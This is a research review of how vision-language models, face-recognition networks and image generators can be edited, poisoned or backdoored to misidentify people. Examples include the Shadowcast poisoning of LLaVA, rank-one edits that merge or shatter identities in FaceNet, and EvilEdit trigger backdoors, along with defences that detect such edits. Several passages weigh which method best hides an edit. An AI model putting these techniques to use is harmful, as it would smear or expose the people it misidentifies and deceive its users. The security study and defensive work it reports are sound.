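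This partial credit matters least near the top of the scale, where an average of 99.1% leaves almost no room for answers other than the false name. Scores in the middle are harder to interpret. A confusion score of 45%, for instance, is only about a quarter of the way from LLaVA's starting point to complete confusion.

In the old-binding test, the option that fits the old person is always A, so a model that tends to answer A scores well regardless of whom it recognises. Random guessing between the two letters would score 50%. A low score doesn't prove that the identity has changed either, because the scorer only checks for the letter A. A badly damaged model that answered every question with "Trump" would appear to have forgotten Biden completely.

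Wu and colleagues note that new-binding scores are well below old-binding scores, which they take as a sign that the model still starts from the old identity. I would not put much weight on that comparison alone, because choosing between two options is easier than writing an answer.

Some of the written questions would also be hard without any editing. For example, one shows a picture of an Irish county and asks about the politics of a neighbouring area. Comparing each score with the same model's score before editing is therefore safer.

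### A new person or a new label?

Wu and colleagues conclude that the edited model still recognises the picture as Biden and outputs the name "Trump" through a link between the two names. This would explain why the edit changes the name but not the university.

On LLaVA, the best evidence for this account comes from MEND. After its edits, the model gave the false name almost every time, but old-binding persistence was almost unchanged at 92.1% and new-binding generalisation had fallen slightly. The edits changed the label and very little else that the model infers from the picture. The results of fine-tuning the language model are less clear. The model's score on Biden's facts fell by 20 points while its score on Trump's did not rise, which looks more like damage than a change of identity.

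EC-Bench does not rule out a simpler explanation, that the edited model may have learned to answer "Trump" to any question that resembles the edited one, whoever it is about. Wu and colleagues made their text-only questions by putting the old name into the edited question, so that "Who is the actor featured in this image?" became "Who is the actor Jack Webb?" If the edited model also answered "Joseph Cotten" when asked about a third actor, there would be no special link between Webb and Cotten, but the benchmark has no such control question. MEND's image locality of 86.8% counts somewhat against this explanation, because some of the image-locality questions also ask who is in a picture, and the answers mostly stayed the same. The explanation remains quite possible for fine-tuning, which has an image locality of 24.3%.

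Low new-binding scores are also weaker evidence of a failed edit than they seem, because an edit could change the identity and still score low. To name Trump's birthplace from a picture, a model has to connect the picture to Trump and then Trump to the city, and even unedited models are bad at such chains. In the text-only experiments of *ImplicitHop* (2026), three large language models answering without written reasoning combined two remembered facts only 37% to 64% of the time, although they could recall each fact separately.

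Two methods did lower LLaVA's old-binding persistence and raise its new-binding generalisation. Fine-tuning the vision side brought the scores to 51.2% and 54.6% respectively. IKE did better, at 45.4% and 63.2%. Its prompt gives the language model a written name to reason from. The same prompt also precedes the text-only question, which presumably explains IKE's confusion score of 66.9%.

### Moving the edit to another layer

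By default, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layer of LLaVA's language model, while MEND and KE changed the last three. Edits that late can do little except change the words the model is about to output, so the researchers repeated the fine-tuning at different depths. Confusion was fairly low when they edited the first few layers, rose markedly through the middle layers and approached 100% near the end.

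At layer 5, fine-tuning still achieved 99.5% efficacy, but confusion fell to 45.1% and new-binding generalisation rose to 53.4%. Moving MEND to layers 15 to 17 reduced confusion from 97.2% to 59.7% and raised image locality to 97.2%. Old-binding persistence did not change, however, so the earlier-layer edit affected text less but did not weaken the picture's association with Biden. On MiniGPT-4, editing earlier layers also reduced confusion but succeeded less often, with efficacy falling from 100% to 82.2% for fine-tuning and from 99.4% to 87.2% for MEND.

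Fine-tuning the vision side leaves the confusion score unchanged on all four models, because a question without a picture never passes through the part that was edited. Text locality is 100% for the same reason.

This method also damages how the model handles other pictures. In LLaVA, it alters the projector, which passes every image to the language model, and image locality drops to 18.8%. In Qwen-VL, it alters the last block of the vision encoder, and image locality drops to 4.0%. Wu and colleagues describe the test images as visually similar to the edited one, but in their published Jack Webb example the comparison picture represents the University of Florida, so an edit with such a low score disturbs far more than lookalikes. Applying MEND to LLaVA's projector preserved more (48.1%), but the false name reached only 70.7% efficacy. The corresponding MiniGPT-4 figures exactly repeat the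 fine-tuning row, apparently because of a copying error, so they don't show whether MEND does better there.

Someone who wants to hide an edit therefore has to choose which side effect to accept. Editing the later layers of the language model corrupts text-only answers about the victim, and editing the vision side corrupts answers about other pictures. The best compromise Wu and colleagues found on LLaVA was to edit the middle layers with MEND, though the confusion score was still more than double the unedited model's.

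They suggest that depth matters because an edit has to come before the model has finished recognising who is in the picture. They cite Venhoff and colleagues, who place recognition in the shallow layers, although, as noted earlier, that does not fit LLaVA. The results are easier to reconcile, because confusion begins to climb steeply in LLaVA's middle layers and the "shallow" MEND edits were already halfway up the network.

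If an edit has to come before recognition, the remedy may not work on newer designs. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B represent the entity almost from the first layer, which would leave hardly any earlier language layers to edit. Wu and colleagues varied the edit's location only on LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. Venhoff and colleagues trained their probes on 50 classes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures of objects and animals. Neither group measured where these models recognise a human face.

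### New photographs, captions and crowds

A false name is of limited use if it attaches to only one photograph. On VLKEB, the benchmark by Huang and colleagues that supplied the edits for EC-Bench, the new name usually carried over to other images. *MMKE-Bench* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) cites results in which fine-tuned LLaVA gave the new name for 99.6% of edited images and 95.5% of other images of the same entity.

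*MIKE* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024) is a harder test and is closer to the situation of a private person. It has at least five pictures of each entity and excludes every entity that the models could already name. Of the 1,103 entities left, 28% are people. An edit therefore gives a name to an unfamiliar face instead of replacing a name the model knows. Half of the score depends on the whole name appearing, so partial credit counts for less than in EC-Bench.

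On BLIP-2, a small vision-language model, MEND scored 87.2% on the edited picture and 67.3% on a new one. When Li and colleagues asked for a caption that named everyone and everything in a new picture, the score fell to 16.7%. IKE's score fell further, from 94.2% for a short answer about a new picture to 8.8% for a caption. SERAC scored 69.8% on captions, but it also changed most answers about other entities. A model that reliably gives a false name when a user asks "Who is this?" may therefore omit it when the same user asks for a description of the scene.

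When shown pictures of several entities and asked whether the named one was among them, yes or no, BLIP-2 answered correctly 50.3% of the time after editing with MEND, no better than chance, and every time after editing with SERAC.

An attacker with several photographs can do better. Editing with more than one image of the same entity raised MEND's score for captions of the edited pictures from 48.7% to as much as 81.2%. The second picture helped most, and the gains flattened out after three or four. Adding random noise to a single picture also raised the score on new images, from 67.3% to 75.5%. The extra pictures tended to lower image locality, so the model is also more likely to give the victim's false name to other people.

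Li and colleagues also edited BLIP-2's vision encoder, which worked far worse than editing the language model. They suspect that the connecting module, which stayed frozen, blocked the change. Vision-side fine-tuning succeeded in EC-Bench, but for LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, Wu and colleagues edited the connecting module itself. Evidently, a description of where to edit needs to be more specific than "the vision side."

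Locality scores also vary widely between benchmarks. MEND preserved 86.8% of LLaVA's answers about other images in EC-Bench, but only 35.1% of BLIP-2's in MIKE. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often an edit leaves other people unaffected.

### Facts that go with the name

A deceiver may want to attach a story as well as a name to a face. MMKE-Bench tests something similar with edits written as short descriptions in ordinary language. One group of edits adds information about a particular user's life, including pets, belongings and favourite singers. The test questions concern the user's relationship to what is pictured.

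This is much harder than changing a name. On LLaVA, the best method, IKE, scored 62.7% on questions about the edited picture and 62.8% with a new picture. Du and colleagues then placed the edited subject beside another of the same kind and asked a question that required picking out the right one, for example by hair colour. No method scored above 23.7%. These scores include partial credit for individual tokens, so completely correct answers were probably rarer.

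Even when an edit makes a model learn a false fact, the model may repeat it only in answer to some kinds of question. Fu and colleagues trace the text-only failures described earlier to separate groups of neurons for picture and text-only questions. In InstructBLIP, the neurons that contributed most to answers about a picture overlapped by only about 2% with those that contributed most to text-only answers. In Qwen-VL, the overlap was around 30%.

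After SERAC's edits to LLaVA, the new fact appeared in only 26.6% of Fu and colleagues' text-only tests. In EC-Bench, however, SERAC's edits to the same model spread readily into text, with confusion reaching 75.4%. The wording of the questions may explain the difference. EC-Bench's text-only questions copy the edited question almost word for word, so SERAC's classifier may be more likely to match them to the stored edit. Fu and colleagues generated separate text-only questions and also required the whole answer to match.

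Plain fine-tuning behaved consistently in both studies. In Fu and colleagues' experiments on LLaVA, it produced the new fact for 99.7% of text-only questions and nearly all questions with a picture, but the score for preserving unrelated answers fell to about 21 out of 100. This crudest method therefore suits an attacker who wants a discreditable falsehood to appear even when the victim is only named in text, but it also visibly changes the model in other ways.

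### Do newer methods do better?

Newer methods are better at leaving answers about other people's pictures unchanged, but not much better at building a false identity. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called LDKE and tests it on two more recent models, Gemma3-4B and InternVL3.5-8B. For each edit, LDKE finds the feed-forward blocks in the second half of the language model that most raise the probability of the wanted answer, and changes those. A classifier then compares every incoming question with the edit. The model uses the changed weights if the cosine similarity is at least 0.5, and the original weights otherwise.

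On the VLKEB benchmark, the editing method LDKE made Gemma3 give the intended name for 96.8% of edited questions and InternVL3.5 for 97.8%. It preserved more than 99% of answers about other images on both models, while fine-tuning the language model preserved 33.0% on Gemma3 and 18.3% on InternVL3.5. When a question required one further step from the new identity, LDKE scored only 45.2% on Gemma3 and 18.6% on InternVL3.5, the best results of any method on each model.

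The classifier is worse at separating different questions about the same picture. On a benchmark built to test this, LDKE preserved only 23.5% of the answers with InternVL3.5 that should not have changed, compared with 65.2% with Gemma3. Editing the name a model gives a man in a photograph might therefore also change its other answers about the photograph.

Gu and colleagues also applied edits in succession. After ten edits, LDKE's success rate was close to zero, while LiveEdit, a method designed for long series, remained effective through a hundred. That limitation would matter little to someone targeting one person. LDKE's routing might be an obstacle, because it needs code that chooses between two sets of weights, and someone who downloaded only a standard copy of the model would not get that code. Gu and colleagues did not measure identity confusion, so it is unknown whether the classifier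 would keep a false name out of text-only answers about the original person.

### Shadowcast: poisoned photographs

An attacker can get the same false name into a model by poisoning its training data, without touching its weights. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used this method, and one of its tasks was to make LLaVA-1.5 identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden.

Anyone checking the training data could spot pictures of Trump captioned with Biden's name, so Xu and colleagues started from real photographs of Biden and wrote captions that mentioned him. They then altered the pixels slightly, by at most 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, until the vision encoder represented each photograph much as it represented one of Trump. A person sees a picture of Biden with a correct caption, but the model is trained on something close to a picture of Trump paired with text about Biden. Each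 image took about 86 seconds to make.

The researchers mixed the poisoned examples into 3,500 clean ones and fine-tuned LLaVA on the combined set. With 30 poisoned examples, the model called Trump Biden in more than 60% of photographs it had not seen in training, and with 50 the rate passed 95%. An answer counted only if it mentioned Biden and did not mention Trump. The model still gave the false name when the questions were worded differently, and its scores on two general benchmarks hardly changed.

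The attacker did not need to know which model the victim would train. Poisoned images made with InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-v2 also worked on LLaVA, though less well, and the attack generally survived image compression and random cropping during training. Xu and colleagues did not test any defence or establish how the attack scales. The fifty poisoned images made up 1.4% of a small dataset, and a developer who trained on far more data might dilute them.

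Two later attacks, described above, each use one half of this method. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) alter image pixels without any training, and Miao and colleagues (2026) train the model without disguising the images.

Shadowcast needs dozens of examples, while an edit needs only one, but with Shadowcast the developer carries out the change by training on them. Xu and colleagues did not ask the poisoned model for Biden's or Trump's biography, so it is not known whether poisoning produces a more coherent false identity than editing.

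### What a deceiver can rely on

A false name is enough for many purposes, because someone who photographs a stranger, asks the model who he is and gets the name of a wanted man may not ask anything more. The evidence from these models indicates that an attacker can cause this misidentification with one picture and an ordinary fine-tuning script.

The deception is more likely to fail as the conversation continues. A model edited to identify Biden as Trump may still give Biden's university, leave the false name out of a caption, or say that Biden himself is called Trump. A private victim could be worse off, because if the model had no earlier identity for the face, it has no old biography to contradict the new name. MIKE's unfamiliar entities come closest to this case, but Li and colleagues tested only whether the model could name or spot them.

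A false identity may also be more consistent in models that reason in writing. When Venhoff and colleagues prompted unedited models to reason before answering, accuracy on facts about pictured entities rose from 28% to 43% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 36% to 48% for Pixtral-12B, but fell by one point for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Once the entity's name is written down, the language model can use it to look up facts. An edited model would write the false name, and could then give the birthplace, career and criminal record that go with it. EC-Bench scores short, direct answers, so its low new-binding figures may understate what an edit could do to a model that reasons first.

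## How can an edit make a face-recognition system confuse two people?

A face-recognition network contains no names, so an edit can only change which photographs it treats as showing the same person. In *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (first posted in 2023, revised in 2024), Irad Zehavi, Roee Nitzan and Adi Shamir altered only a network's last weight matrix, with no further training, and made it accept photographs of Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson as the same person.

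### Faces as directions

FaceNet, the edited network, takes in a face as 76,800 numbers (160 by 160 pixels in three colours) and returns an embedding of 512 numbers. The embedding can be pictured as an arrow in 512-dimensional space, and only its direction matters when two faces are compared. The arrows for photographs of one person form a narrow cone, and training pushes the cones of different people apart.

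The match threshold can be a maximum angle between two arrows or an equivalent distance. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a threshold of 0.25. Two photographs of the actor Rowan Atkinson match because they are 0.12 apart, while a photograph of Atkinson and one of Bruce Lee are 1.32 apart, which is too far to match.

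The network can compare the faces of two people who were not in its training data, which researchers call open-set recognition. This allows an airport or a police force to add people to its gallery without retraining the network. It also allows an attacker to target people without knowing whether they are in the gallery, or who else is.

### Merging two people

Besides the merging of two people's identities, Zehavi and colleagues describe an effect they call shattering, in which the system fails to match photographs of one chosen person with each other.

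The edit relies on projection, which flattens a space along one direction. Shadows flatten height in the same way. When the sun is directly overhead, two birds flying one above the other cast shadows on the same spot. To merge two people, the attacker flattens the space along the line that separates them.

In a three-dimensional example, suppose that person A's face lies at (1, 0, 0), B's at (0, 1, 0) and C's at (0, 0, 1), all at right angles to one another. The direction that separates A from B is (1, −1, 0). Removing it moves both A and B to (½, ½, 0), so the angle between them falls from 90 degrees to zero. C has no component in that direction, so it does not move and remains at right angles to the other two.

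A network's last step is usually a matrix multiplication, and so is a projection. An attacker can therefore combine the two into one matrix of the same size, without adding a layer. The projection alone is a rank-one update, the kind of change ROME makes to a language model. It also lowers the matrix's rank, which is a possible sign of tampering.

The projection doesn't move C because C is at right angles to both A and B. Suppose A has a brother, D, who resembles A and lies at (0.8, 0, 0.6), 37 degrees from A and 90 degrees from B. The same projection moves D to (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), which is 47 degrees from the merged pair. D is now farther from A than before but much closer to B. With a loose enough threshold, the system could start to match D to B as well.

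### Why most people stay apart and the merged pair spreads out

Removing one direction from a 512-dimensional space destroys very little of it, whereas in three dimensions it would destroy a third. Two random directions in 512 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, typically within two or three degrees, so most people's arrows have hardly any component along the line between A and B.

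A short formula gives the size of the effect. Take two arrows of length 1 that have the same component h along the removed direction. The projection leaves the distance between their tips unchanged but shortens both arrows, so the angle between them grows from θ to θ′:

1 − cos θ = (1 − h²)(1 − cos θ′)

For an average face in 512 dimensions, h² is 1/512, and 1 − cos θ grows by only 0.2%.

For photographs of A or B, the same formula gives a much larger change. Both people lie at about 45 degrees to the line that separates them, so h² is about ½ and 1 − cos θ doubles. For example, two photographs of A at (1, 0, 0.2) and (1, 0, −0.2) are 23 degrees apart before the projection and 32 degrees apart after it. The merged group is therefore more spread out than either original, and some pairs within it can miss the threshold, including two photographs of A. Zehavi and colleagues partly correct this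 by also stretching the space in the direction of the merged group, which brings its photographs closer together in angle. More stretching makes the merge more reliable but distorts the space more for everyone else.

### Making one person unmatchable

The edit shatters person A's identity by removing A's own direction instead of the line between two people. This erases what A's photographs have in common and leaves only the small differences between them.

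Two photographs of A at (1, 0.1, 0) and (1, 0, 0.1) are 8 degrees apart. Setting the first coordinate to zero leaves (0, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0, 0.1), which are at right angles. These remaining vectors are short, but the system compares only direction, so it treats them like complete faces. In this three-dimensional example, they happen to point in the same directions as B and C. With 512 dimensions, a remaining vector is unlikely to point toward anyone, so A's photographs mostly match nobody.

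Someone might use this edit to hide from a camera system that looks for wanted people, or to stop it from linking sightings of them in different streets. It could also harm a traveller by making a border gate reject their own passport photograph every time. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) includes a user survey which suggests that such a failure would not seem odd. Of 73 people who had used face recognition, 81% said a system had failed to recognise them and 48% said one had mistaken them for somebody else.

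### The FaceNet experiments

Zehavi and colleagues used two versions of FaceNet, one trained on the VGGFace2 photograph collection and the other on CASIA-WebFace. They took the people to merge or shatter from a third collection. They computed each edit from 90% of a person's photographs and tested it on the rest. They repeated each experiment 100 times, starting from a clean network each time.

The researchers measured the effect on other people with Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard benchmark of 3,000 matching and 3,000 non-matching pairs, and SLLFW, a harder version in which the two faces in each non-matching pair look alike. In most of the experiments, accuracy on these pairs fell by less than 0.05 percentage points, or about three pairs in 6,000.

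The researchers expected pairs of celebrities who differed in sex, skin colour or age to be the hardest to merge. After an edit, photographs of Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson matched in 98.47% of comparisons. The other three pairs, Rihanna and Jeff Bezos, Barack Obama and Elon Musk, and Anthony Mackie and Margot Robbie, each matched in more than 98%. Accuracy on other people fell by between 0.02 and 0.12 points. Shattering worked about as well on ten film stars and models, with photographs of the same person failing to match in 97.02% to 98.31% of comparisons.

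With randomly chosen people, the results depended much more on the benchmark:

| Training photographs | Benchmark | Merging succeeded | Shattering succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | LFW | 94.8% | 97.4% |
| CASIA-WebFace | LFW | 89.7% | 97.7% |
| VGGFace2 | SLLFW | 77.5% | 99.5% |
| CASIA-WebFace | SLLFW | 67.5% | 99.5% |

Merging scores are lower on SLLFW because telling lookalikes apart requires a stricter threshold, which the loose group of merged faces more often fails to meet. The scores don't show that lookalikes are hard to merge, because the researchers used the benchmark's pairs only to find the most accurate threshold and took the merged people from elsewhere. Zehavi and colleagues suggest that choosing the threshold on lookalike pairs reduces the danger of merging, though it also makes shattering slightly easier. It may do little to protect a police search that ranks a gallery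 by similarity, because two merged people could be too far apart to pass a strict threshold and still be much closer to each other than to anyone else in the gallery.

The accuracy figures, which average over thousands of other people, could also hide serious harm to someone like D.

### Several edits in one network

The attack also works on a network that has already been edited. Zehavi and colleagues shattered all ten celebrities in one copy of FaceNet, as if ten attackers had each edited it without knowing about the others. Every edit succeeded in more than 96% of comparisons, and accuracy on other people fell from 99.35% to 98.87%. When they made four merges in one network, each succeeded in at least 97.9% of comparisons, and accuracy fell to 98.98%.

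Each edit uses up one of the 512 directions, and the directions for different people are nearly perpendicular, so a later edit hardly disturbs an earlier one. Many edits together do reduce accuracy, however. Khan, Smith and Kulkarni (2026), in *WIP*, a draft on defending against this attack, merged 40 pairs of people in one FaceNet model, and accuracy on everyone else fell from 99.8% to 89.8%. Shattering 40 people lowered accuracy by only about three points, although shattering became less effective when the number of people was very large. An attacker with a single victim would need far fewer edits than this.

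### A shared record instead of a false name

If a face-recognition network has been edited to treat A and B as the same person, a search with A's photograph can return B's record. The operator then sees B's name, address and criminal history, which are all correct for B and so don't contradict the false match. By contrast, a vision-language model that calls Biden "Trump" but still gives Biden's university provides a detail that conflicts with the false name.

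The attacker has less control over what the victim appears to be. The network cannot attach a slur or a crime to a face because it doesn't process text. The accusation must already be in the gallery or come from the setting of the other photograph, as it did for Angela Lipps. Zehavi and colleagues call deliberately causing such a mix-up a false-linkage attack, and give the example of a criminal who uses it to appear to have been on a different street.

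### Does it work beyond FaceNet?

The attacker needs photographs of the people concerned as well as access to the network's weights. The experiments used celebrities with many pictures online and did not vary the number of photographs, so it is uncertain how well the edit would work with a few photographs of a private person.

FaceNet dates from 2015, and the geometry of other networks is less suited to these attacks. Bowditch, Paterson and colleagues (2025), in *Variance Dichotomy in Feature Spaces of Facial Recognition Systems*, found that the embeddings of several leading systems lie close to a lower-dimensional subspace, which weakened both merging and shattering. If faces effectively occupied only 50 directions, for instance, removing one would reduce the average face's squared length by 2% instead of 0.2%. But they call this a weak defence and propose a way for an attacker to overcome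 it.

Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025) found in *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* that traits such as hair colour, and even image contrast, affect how networks arrange face embeddings. An edit aimed at one person could therefore have a greater effect on people who share these traits with that person.

### Attacks that need a trigger

Most other research on tampered face recognition concerns backdoors that respond to a trigger, something the attacker wears or adds to the picture. In an example from *From Detection to Correction* (2025), the attacker puts subtle makeup on training photographs of one man and labels them as Donald Trump, so the network learns to associate the makeup with Trump. Merging needs no trigger, so a defence that searches for suspicious makeup or glasses would not detect it.

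Many earlier backdoors also targeted networks that choose from a fixed list of people. Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, found that these attacks performed poorly in open-set recognition, and devised a training method that made them effective there. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, then showed that poisoned training data alone was enough. In their version, an insider enrols in the gallery while wearing the trigger, and anyone who wears it later matches the insider. The attack succeeded in up to 100% of comparisons on five types of network, most of them newer than FaceNet.

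A complete system is harder to fool than the recognition network alone. Before a face reaches the network, one component finds and aligns it, and another, the antispoofer, checks that it is not a printed photograph or a replayed video. In one pipeline that Le Roux and colleagues examined closely, the antispoofer let through only about 20% of faces with a small patch as the trigger. A pattern covering the whole face worked better, with 71.3% of the attempted matches passing every stage. They also trained a network to respond to a beige sticky note and tested it on ten people. The note worked about 70% of the time when both photographs were taken on the same day, but only about 20% when they were taken on different days.

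A merge would probably avoid most of these obstacles, since the person in front of the camera shows a real, uncovered face. But Zehavi and colleagues tested only the recognition network, so it is still an assumption that a merge would work in a complete system.

An attacker can make two people match without tampering with the recognition network, so inspecting that network's weights would not reveal the attack. Le Roux and colleagues also put a backdoor in the component that finds faces, so that a trigger made it misplace the eyes and mouth. An unmodified recognition network then matched the distorted faces, and up to 93.4% of the attempted matches succeeded when run through the whole system. Chen and colleagues changed no networks and instead had an insider enrol while wearing a specially designed patch, so that anyone wearing the same patch could match the stored embedding.

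### Looking for a disagreement

Le Roux and colleagues propose a defence that drops the identities a network learns suspiciously fast during training. It cannot protect against an edit made after training.

Unnervik and colleagues look for backdoors by comparing two networks. They use a linear translation to convert one network's embedding of a photograph into the other's format, and a poor fit suggests that one of the networks has a backdoor. They tested this only on backdoors activated by triggers. An edit that merges two people's identities is also a linear change, so a translation into the edited network's format may learn the merge too, and the networks would seem to agree. Translating out of the edited network's format should expose the merge, because the translation cannot restore the difference that the edit removed.

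Khan and colleagues designed their defence for this edit, and it needs only one network. The edit alters the last layer, so the layer before it still separates Freeman from Johansson. For each pair of photographs, their method uses each of the two layers to estimate how likely it is that the people are different, and it raises an alarm if the estimates differ widely. The defender needs 64 matching and 64 non-matching pairs to calibrate the method, but does not need a clean copy of the network.

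They tested it on 1,000 FaceNet models with one merged pair each and another 1,000 with four shattered people each. At a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 ordinary pairs, it caught 95.6% of merged pairs and 92.0% of shattered people. At one per 10,000, it still caught 92.5% of merged pairs. Even that rate could be too high for a search that compares one face with a gallery of a million, which would produce about 100 false alarms, unless the operator checked only the top few results.

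The method works best when the merged people look very different. If they look alike, the earlier layer may not clearly distinguish them either, and the method may miss the merge. This is a serious gap, because an investigator is more likely to believe a false match between two people who resemble each other. An attacker could also defeat the comparison by changing the earlier layers, although that would take more than an edit to the last matrix.

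## How can an edit change whose face an image generator draws?

Unlike a face-recognition network, a text-to-image generator receives a person's name as part of the prompt, so an edit can change which face it draws for a name or description. Most of the research uses versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight diffusion models first released in 2022, and much of it aims to bring a model up to date or make it less biased.

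### From words to a face

When someone types "a photo of the Prince of Wales", the text encoder splits the prompt into tokens and turns each one into a vector. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, this encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. The encoder processes the tokens from left to right, so the vector for "Wales" also carries information about the words before it.

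At every step of removing noise, the image network draws on these vectors through 16 cross-attention layers. Each layer has two matrices, W_K and W_V, which convert each text vector into a key and a value. Each region of the unfinished picture supplies a query. The layer compares the query with all the keys and gives the region an average of the values, weighted towards the keys that match best:

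output = softmax(QKᵀ/√m) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and m is the length of a key. The softmax function turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Roughly, a word's key determines which parts of the picture the word affects, and its value determines what the word adds there. A region where a head is forming might attend mostly to "Wales", whose value would push the region towards one man's features.

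This leaves two places to edit, the text encoder and the matrices W_K and W_V. Changing the encoder can make "the Prince of Wales" produce a vector like the one for another man's name. Changing W_K and W_V instead keeps the phrase's vector the same but gives it a different visual meaning.

### Editing the cross-attention layers

Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023) took the second route in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, with a method called TIME. The editor supplies a source prompt, such as "a pack of roses", and a destination prompt, such as "a pack of blue roses". TIME pairs the tokens the two prompts share. It then changes the matrices so that "roses" in the first prompt gives nearly the same key and value as "roses" in the second, where the encoder has already added some information from "blue".

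For each matrix W, TIME looks for a new matrix W′ that minimises

Σᵢ ‖W′cᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + λ‖W′ − W‖²

Here cᵢ is the vector of a source token and vᵢ* is the output the editor wants for it. The second term penalises changes to the old weights, and λ scales the penalty. A formula gives the exact minimum, so no training is needed.

With a single vector c of length 1, the answer takes only a few lines. At the minimum, the derivative is zero:

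(W′c − v*)cᵀ + λ(W′ − W) = 0

Multiplying on the right by c, and writing v_old for the original output Wc, gives

W′c = (λ·v_old + v*) / (λ + 1)

With λ = 0.1, the edit moves the output about 91% of the way from its old value to the target. The change to the matrix is the rank-one update worked out by hand earlier, slightly weakened by the penalty, so it also affects people whose names have similar vectors, perhaps because they share a surname.

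Raising λ protects other prompts but weakens the edit. In one of Orgad and colleagues' examples, the edit makes the model draw cows on a beach. With a low λ, the model also draws goats on a beach, and with a high λ, its paintings of cows still don't show a beach.

TIME changes 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters in about 0.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Orgad and colleagues tested it on 104 edits, mostly of everyday things, and scored with CLIP whether each image was closer to the new description than to the old one. For the edited prompts, 88.1% of images were closer to the new description, compared with 10.5% before editing. The figure was 69.0% for related prompts that the edit was also meant to change. On neighbouring prompts that it was meant to leave unchanged, accuracy fell from 90.1% to 68.3%.

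Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, addressed the damage to neighbours with a method called UCE. The editor lists a set E of concepts to change and a set P of concepts to preserve, and the formula minimises

Σ_E ‖W′c − v*‖² + Σ_P ‖W′c − Wc‖²

TIME's penalty discourages change equally in every direction, while UCE's second term specifically protects the listed concepts. UCE could erase the styles of 100 artists from one copy of Stable Diffusion before image quality began to suffer. With 500 erased, the pictures no longer matched their prompts well. The edit made each artist's name produce the same output as a general word such as "art", which detached the name from what the model had learned about it. These experiments tested painting styles, not faces.

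CLIP is a lenient test of all these edits, because an image only has to be closer to one description than to another. In *What Does Weight-Space Programming Add to Diffusion Editing?*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to rescore TIME on 24 of its own edits. An image passed only if it still showed the subject and matched the new description. TIME's pass rate was 71.2% on the edited prompts but only 38.1% on related ones. Some of the shortfall comes from the generator, since the unedited model passed only 57.1% of the time on the related prompts when given the full description.

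### A new Prince of Wales

TIME depends on the two prompts sharing words, so it is better suited to changing "roses" to "blue roses" than to linking a title to the name of the person who holds it. *ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023) edits the text encoder instead, and one of its main tests is changing who holds a role. Each such edit specifies a phrase such as "The President of the United States", the person the model currently draws for it (Donald Trump) and the person it should draw instead (Joe Biden).

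ReFACT applies ROME's formula to one layer of the encoder, with a key that represents the phrase. It searches for a new value that moves the encoder's summary of the phrase toward its summary of "Joe Biden" and away from its summaries of "Donald Trump" and unrelated texts such as "A cat". The edit changes 0.24% of the model's parameters and leaves the image network unchanged.

Arad and colleagues built a set of 100 edits to the roles of politicians, musicians and fictional characters, and to the appearance of some objects. One edit changes the Prince of Wales from Charles to William, and another changes Japan's prime minister from Shinzo Abe to Fumio Kishida. They also made the generator draw Beyoncé as Canada's prime minister, even when the prompt used the abbreviation "PM".

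| Stable Diffusion 1.4, roles and appearances | Efficacy | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.2% | 3.8% | 99.4% |
| TIME, adapted to this task | 52.2% | 42.7% | 75.4% |
| ReFACT | 93.4% | 86.8% | 95.4% |

When an edit makes "the Prince of Wales" produce William, the specificity test checks that "Prince Charles", "Prince Harry" and "The Queen" don't start to produce him too. ReFACT passes such tests about 95% of the time, which is reassuring when the edit is a correction but would also make a false edit to a description hard to notice. If an edit made a phrase describing a crime produce an innocent celebrity's face, images generated from the celebrity's name would probably look normal.

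The scores are weaker evidence of how good the likeness is, because CLIP again chose between two descriptions, so a picture could count as William because it looked less like Charles. Arad and colleagues also report that editing a single facial feature with ReFACT sometimes made the face look like a different person, and that TIME preserved the face better. An edit meant only to update a celebrity's appearance could therefore accidentally change who the person appears to be.

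Several false identities can coexist in one model. Arad and colleagues made 90 edits to a model one after another, some to roles and others to objects, and these worked almost as well as edits each made alone to a fresh copy.

All these edits make a phrase produce something the generator can already draw. Orgad and colleagues found that TIME succeeded more often where the unedited model could produce the target from an explicit prompt (a correlation of 0.73), and they note that it does not teach new visual concepts. An editor can therefore specify a celebrity's face by name alone, but private people have some protection because the model has probably never learned their faces and usually can't draw them from their names.

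### The same objective with a harmful target

*EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses TIME's objective with a harmful phrase as the destination. One of its edits makes Stable Diffusion draw a speed limit sign when the prompt asks for a stop sign. The researchers call this a backdoor, though the trigger is an ordinary phrase. A person's name could also be the trigger.

In EvilEdit's main test, which made a phrase about a cat produce a zebra, all 1,000 images showed a zebra. The edit took about one second and needed no training data. An earlier attack, BadT2I, took around 12 hours in the same comparison and succeeded 47.5% of the time. EvilEdit barely changed image quality on ordinary prompts. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones and is lower for better images, rose from 16.16 to 16.29.

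Wang and colleagues also tested a version that takes a photograph as its target instead of a phrase. It again succeeded every time, but the photograph showed a zebra, and the classifier counted any zebra as a success. Using a photograph weakens the protection that private people get from being unknown to the model, but a false identification needs one recognisable person, which is a much more demanding target than any zebra.

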